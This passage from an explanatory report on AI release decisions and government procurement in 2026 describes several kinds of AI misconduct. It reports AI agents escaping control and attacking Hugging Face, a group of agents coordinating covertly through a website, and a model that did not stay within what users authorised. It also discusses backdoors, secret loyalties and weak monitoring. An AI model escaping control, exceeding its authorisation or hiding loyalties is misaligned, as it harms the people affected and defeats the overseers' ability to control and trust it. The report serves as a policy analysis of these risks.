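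OpenAI had a similar argument with its critics in February, when it first treated a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as "High" risk for cyberattacks. The critics said the framework required extra protection against the model misbehaving inside the company. OpenAI replied that this requirement applied only to models that could also work by themselves for long periods, and it said GPT-5.3-Codex had not been shown to do that. In July, Johnson pointed out that the models in the Hugging Face attack could clearly work by themselves for long periods.

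On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the Critical level, Reuters reported. It confirmed the rating on 1 September and began releasing the model two days later, with the model's most powerful cyber abilities restricted to a small group. OpenAI may have specified its new safeguards by then, which would have met the framework's literal requirements. But the framework lets OpenAI decide when a model is Critical and which safeguards are sufficient, so the company could release a model too early without breaking its own rules.

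### Models withheld and training paused

OpenAI and Anthropic have also held back models they could have sold. The table lists the main decisions of 2026, along with related pauses in training and testing.

| Decision | What the company gave up | Who could verify it | Had harm already occurred? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic limits the release of Claude Mythos Preview, April | Sales to most customers | Anyone could see the limit, but few could test the model | None publicly known |
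| Anthropic stops cybersecurity testing, by August | Results from those tests | Anthropic and any outside testers involved | Yes, its models had breached three organisations |
| OpenAI delays Astra, August | Some weeks of sales | Anyone could see the later launch, but not the original plan | Yes, at Hugging Face |
| OpenAI pauses some training, August | Two weeks of training, and longer for its largest run | OpenAI, unless it showed outsiders its records | Yes, at Hugging Face |
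| OpenAI pauses training again, September | Work on its most capable models | OpenAI, unless it showed outsiders its records | Yes, in earlier incidents |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | A launch planned for October | Anyone could see that it was missing, but not the test results | Yes, with earlier models |
| OpenAI postpones its listing, September | Money from a public share sale until at least 2027 | Anyone | Yes, at Hugging Face |

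Mythos Preview is the only case in which the company acted before a publicly known accident. Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations so that they could find and repair weaknesses in important software before attackers had a similar model. A shortage of computing capacity could also explain the decision, since Anthropic has told investors that customers wanted more than it could supply. But if capacity had been the only problem, Anthropic could have sold access to the highest bidders. Choosing organisations that could repair important software fits its stated reason better.

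Publicity is harder to rule out as a motive for limiting Mythos Preview. A model described as too dangerous for general sale sounds very capable, and some of the organisations that received it could become large customers. Anthropic may also have wanted to avoid liability if attackers misused the model. By June, Anthropic had customers for two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so limiting Mythos Preview probably cost it a few months of sales at most.

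The decisions in August followed actual harm. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI delayed Astra because hackers might use it to overwhelm human defenders, and that Anthropic had stopped testing its AI on cybersecurity problems after disclosing its own breaches. Halting those tests protected other companies from another escape but left Anthropic with less evidence about what its models could do, so a pause in testing does not always mean a more careful release.

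OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. The attack on Hugging Face explains the timing much better than a shortage of chips does. Pausing training could have freed chips to serve customers, but OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, only days before it needed capacity to launch Astra. Publicity may also have mattered, since OpenAI was trying to repair its reputation.

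Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reported that OpenAI disclosed another escape in late September and paused training for the second time in three months. The pause also covered testing and tool use by its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. WYSO reported that more than 15 states and a US senator were already investigating OpenAI by then. A further escape during those investigations could have been very expensive, so legal exposure gave OpenAI a strong reason to stop. A chip shortage is a poor explanation for stopping such a wide range of work right after an escape.

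OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of restraint, because it followed bad results from tests of the model itself. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within what users authorised. For example, an agent asked to tidy a folder should not open the user's email just because that would make the job easier. Three outside scientists quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* welcomed the decision. One of them, Andrea Baronchelli, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He added that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

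Other motives could have contributed. OpenAI's flagship model, Astra, had been on sale for less than a month, so the company may have lost less by waiting than it would have earlier in the year. Releasing a model after it failed an internal test would have given investigators and future plaintiffs useful evidence. Chip shortages could make any new launch less attractive, though no report has linked them to this decision. Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance group at Oxford, wanted independent oversight because outsiders could not see how OpenAI made its decision.

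OpenAI's postponed listing is the weakest case. Altman said on 12 September that OpenAI would not go public until 2027 because of safety concerns, on the same day that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower AI development. But OpenAI had already suggested that it would probably not be ready before then. Calling the delay a safety measure was also good publicity, and going public would have required OpenAI to tell investors about the several serious legal risks it now faced. Postponing the listing may ease the pressure for good quarterly results, but OpenAI can still release models as quickly as before.

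If lawsuits and investigations made OpenAI more careful, the company deserves less credit for good intentions, but the case that financial incentives can encourage careful testing becomes stronger. Supporters of that view still have to explain why OpenAI took most of these steps only after its agents had attacked another company, since the threat of losing customers and paying damages should have encouraged it to act earlier.

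### What leaks and announcements leave out

Most public evidence about release decisions comes from people with a reason to share it. Employees are more likely to contact a reporter about a rushed test than about one that finished on time. Companies are more likely to announce a delay that makes them look responsible than a test they cut short. Neither has much reason to describe an ordinary review.

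Outsiders cannot work out how often a developer rushes releases by counting public stories about rushed and delayed ones, because the count depends on what staff leak and what the company announces. Suppose a developer makes 30 release decisions, of which it rushes six, delays six for safety and handles 18 normally. It will look cautious if staff leak two of the rushed releases and the company announces all six delays, but reckless if staff leak all six rushed releases and the company announces only one delay.

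Release dates are also weak evidence of what happens inside a company before a launch. A developer could delay a launch for months and still put other people at risk by using the model internally. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in September 2026 that developers often run new models internally with little safety testing and with safeguards switched off. OpenAI said it had "intentionally not enabled" its safeguards during the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, and one of the models involved was unreleased.

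Companies may also fail to disclose incidents. Outside researchers found that another group of OpenAI's agents had apparently escaped in May and used a German website to communicate with one another. The researchers believed that OpenAI had known about this and never disclosed it. OpenAI did not respond to NPR's request for comment, so this remains the researchers' account. If they are right, anyone who relied on the company's announcements in early summer would have thought its models were under better control than they were.

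The record contains one clear case of early release. Microsoft gave users in India access to GPT-4 before the Deployment Safety Board had reviewed it, so the company lacked the evidence its own process required, even if the model was fairly safe. The GPT-4o case shows that OpenAI let a launch date limit testing, but not that the evidence was too weak to justify the release. The claim about GPT-4 Turbo remains unproven. Astra may be the most serious case if Rodriguez's account of its inconclusive tests is right, although OpenAI added restrictions before launch.

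These cases show that developers sometimes release models too early or test them under too much time pressure, but not how often. To measure that, researchers would need to know, for every launch, the finish date testers requested, the date they actually finished and whether they recommended release. Leaving out uneventful launches would distort the count with the same selection bias that affects these cases.

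## Governments as buyers of AI

A developer that decides when its own safety rules apply may still have to satisfy a customer's rules. Governments are unusual customers because they can also regulate, investigate and prosecute the companies they buy from. Some hope public purchasing will correct commercial incentives, since a government that buys only well-tested models gives developers a reason to test them well. Others fear it adds its own incentives, because officials also want models that are cheap, available soon and unrestricted.

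### How buying a model can change it

A buyer can write requirements into the contract, test the product before using it and threaten to switch suppliers. The US Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) has done all three with Anthropic's Claude. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the details in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

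Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work. The commercial version has safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a monitor that scores each prompt for risk. It cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was also looser, and by January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations.

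In this case a government purchase clearly led to a version of the product with fewer safeguards. That may have been reasonable, because soldiers and spies have legitimate uses for abilities that a developer would not want to give to the general public. In 2025 the commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic had to fix the problem.

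The purchase also added tests that Anthropic neither runs nor supervises. Before the Pentagon uses a new Claude model, Pentagon staff and outside cloud companies check the model's security and give it prompts that resemble real tasks. A tester that will use the model has good reason to look for faults that would disrupt its work, but less reason to look for harm to other people. No public evidence shows whether these tests have ever delayed or blocked a model.

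### From a contract to an ultimatum

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. Anthropic could not enforce these limits technically or see how the Pentagon used Claude. While the limits were in force, the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

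That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept the two limits. In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services. On 24 February he met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. He threatened otherwise to designate the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or to treat it as essential to national security and invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

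Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He made the designation formal on 3 March, relying on a four-page memo that Under Secretary Emil Michael had written the day before. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

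The $200 million gave the Pentagon little power over Anthropic, which took in that much in just over a day in the third quarter of 2026. The threat of exclusion was far more serious. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than 100 business customers raised concerns with the company, and one partner switched to a rival's model for a contract with the US drug regulator. According to Nolan, Anthropic later warned investors that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

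### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. The table compares the cases, based on Lin's order and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

| | California case | Washington, D.C. case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| What counts as a risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
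| First ruling | Lin blocked the measures on 26 March | Three judges refused to suspend the designation on 8 April |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the government, by two votes to one, 25 September |

Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing the company for criticising it in public. The government first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during a military operation. It dropped that claim after Anthropic showed that the company had no access to the models once the Pentagon had installed them. The government then argued that Anthropic might supply a sabotaged version in future. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than other AI models whose workings are hard to inspect. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

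The judges in Washington read the other law more broadly. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulating the product, even if Anthropic had no bad motive. They had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic had "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

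The September ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in Pentagon work, but does not ban Claude across the federal government. This is much narrower than what Hegseth announced in February. In the California case, the government's lawyers said that contractors could still use Claude in work for other customers, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

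On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026) expected the court to agree to a rehearing because, in three major cases since 2018, it had reversed rulings that had favoured the government (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

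### Who should set the terms of use

Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. If every supplier could add its own moral limits, the armed forces would have to follow different rules for each tool, and a commander might discover during an operation that a tool would not do what he needed. Michael said Anthropic had proposed in December 2025 that the Pentagon call the company in real time whenever it wanted an exception to one of the limits. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said operational control belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026). Allowing "all lawful uses" also leaves some limits in place, since Congress and the courts still decide what is lawful.

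Amodei accepted that the military makes military decisions. But he argued that Anthropic understood how its models fail and that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also thought existing surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which is hard to reconcile with the charge that he wanted a veto over its operations.

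The government's argument is a good reason to let the Pentagon buy from another company, which Anthropic never disputed. It is a much weaker reason to stop the Treasury from using Claude or to tell contractors to drop it from non-military work. Anthropic also has a stronger case for its limit on weapons than for its limit on surveillance. The Pentagon could test whether Claude is reliable enough to control weapons, and Anthropic has relevant expertise. How much surveillance a democracy should allow is a political question, and a developer has no special authority on it beyond its right to refuse a sale.

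Anthropic based its objections partly on its own training and testing of Claude. To that extent, a government buyer was pressing a developer to act against an unfavourable finding about the developer's own model. Anthropic refused even though it stood to lose billions. Short-term profit therefore does not explain its choice, although its reputation for safety helps it win other customers.

Other developers may conclude that safeguards are bad for business. Seventeen former national security officials told the appeals court that no company could keep a promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to such a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. This prediction is plausible, but no developer has publicly said that it dropped a safeguard for this reason. OpenAI announced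 its own deal with the Pentagon at the height of the dispute. Amodei told his staff that the protections in that deal were "safety theater", though he was criticising a competitor that had just won the business.

A developer with a much better model may also be able to resist. In April 2026, weeks after the designation, government agencies began arranging to use Anthropic's Mythos model. Lin cited this as evidence that officials did not really see the company as a saboteur.

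### "Unbiased" AI and one-dollar offers

In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires US civilian agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. First, a model's answers to factual questions must be truthful and make any uncertainty clear. Second, its developer must not deliberately build partisan judgements into its answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

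In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies, said that sellers of AI models must provide a usage policy, documents such as a system card, guidance for users and a way to report bad answers. An agency can ask for more, including the developer's own bias test results. The agency buying the model decides whether it complies, and OMB set no standard test or pass mark. If a seller breaks the rules and doesn't fix the problem, the agency can end the contract and charge the seller for removing the model.

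These terms reward developers for documenting their models, but not for testing them for dangerous abilities. A model that could help someone build a weapon would meet them as long as its answers on history and politics satisfied the agency. The terms may also reward developers for pleasing whoever is in office, because the administration's officials judge what counts as partisan.

An OMB memo from April 2025 requires agencies to test AI before they use it for high-impact purposes, such as decisions about people's benefits or health care. But an agency's senior AI official can waive the requirement, and the tests cover one use of a model, not everything it can do. The memo also excludes national security systems, where mistakes could be among the most serious.

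The prices governments pay for AI give developers little immediate reward for careful testing. In August 2025 the US General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for other federal agencies, announced that each agency could buy ChatGPT or Claude for $1. Google offered Gemini for 47 cents. The announced terms covered price, access and security, and none of the three prices depended on safety test results.

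At these prices, developers presumably hope to make their money later. Suppose a developer loses $2 million serving a department in the first year, then expects to earn $1 million a year from renewals. If it discounts future profit at 10% a year, as in the example based on Klein and Leffler's model, the renewals are worth $10 million today. The developer has good reason to avoid faults that would make the department leave. But if the staff have built their work around the model by then, the department may stay despite the faults because leaving would cost too much. Whether the offers have changed any developer's tests is unknown.

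### When the buyer is also the evaluator

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests leading models for the Department of Commerce. It belongs to the executive branch, which also buys those models and does not want the ones it relies on to serve someone else. CAISI therefore has a good reason to look for faults such as backdoors, which make a model misbehave in response to a particular trigger, and secret loyalties, which lead a model to favour one person or organisation whenever it can.

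Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman argue that CAISI and other agencies will look for hidden loyalty to a developer or a foreign power, but not for loyalty to the officials they work for. Those officials can reward a developer whose model is loyal to them, because they control federal contracts, export licences for chips, and competition cases. The contracts include 2025 agreements worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies. A developer that expected faster approval or an advantage in bidding could bias its model without being asked.

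One of CAISI's published evaluations fits the first half of this argument. In September 2025, CAISI compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American models and reported that DeepSeek's repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often. The evaluation did not include a matching test for bias towards the US government. CAISI may only have been studying what its superiors had asked it to study, and the omission is not evidence that any American model has such a bias.

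Dillingham and colleagues describe a motive and an opportunity but no known case. Their argument also weakens over time, because a new president would have strong reason to look for loyalty to the last one. They propose a team of evaluators under Congress. This would give the evaluators a different employer, but the same party may control both Congress and the presidency.

Until Congress acts, they want independent researchers to test the commercial models that officials use. Yet they also cite an experiment in which auditors found a hidden goal only if they had the model's weights and training data, while a team that could only put questions to the model failed. Researchers with ordinary access could therefore miss a well-hidden loyalty, and a clean result from them might give false reassurance. (Two of the three work for the Foundation for American Innovation, which filed a brief supporting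 Anthropic in the Washington case.)

### The EU pays for tests instead

The European AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models, also buys evaluation work. In 2025 it invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million in total. Most were for work on specific dangers, including biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control over AI. The Office buys this work to help it enforce the law, not to choose a model for its own staff, so an unfavourable report would not disrupt a purchase. Because the Office pays the evaluators, they do not depend on developers for their fees.

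The evaluator may also depend less on the developer for access. The European Commission, which includes the AI Office, has had the power since August 2026 to evaluate these models itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and to fine a developer that refuses access. CAISI's tests rely on voluntary agreements, though an American developer that stopped cooperating might worry about its government contracts.

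The Commission has a stake in what evaluators find. It may welcome alarming findings that justify a new law, or findings that embarrass American competitors of European companies. An evaluator that wants another contract has a reason to supply such findings. Nobody has yet publicly linked a change in a model or its release date to these contracts. Founders Pledge also helped pay for the AI Office's manipulation tests, so a foundation worried about AI can still influence which tests a government gets.
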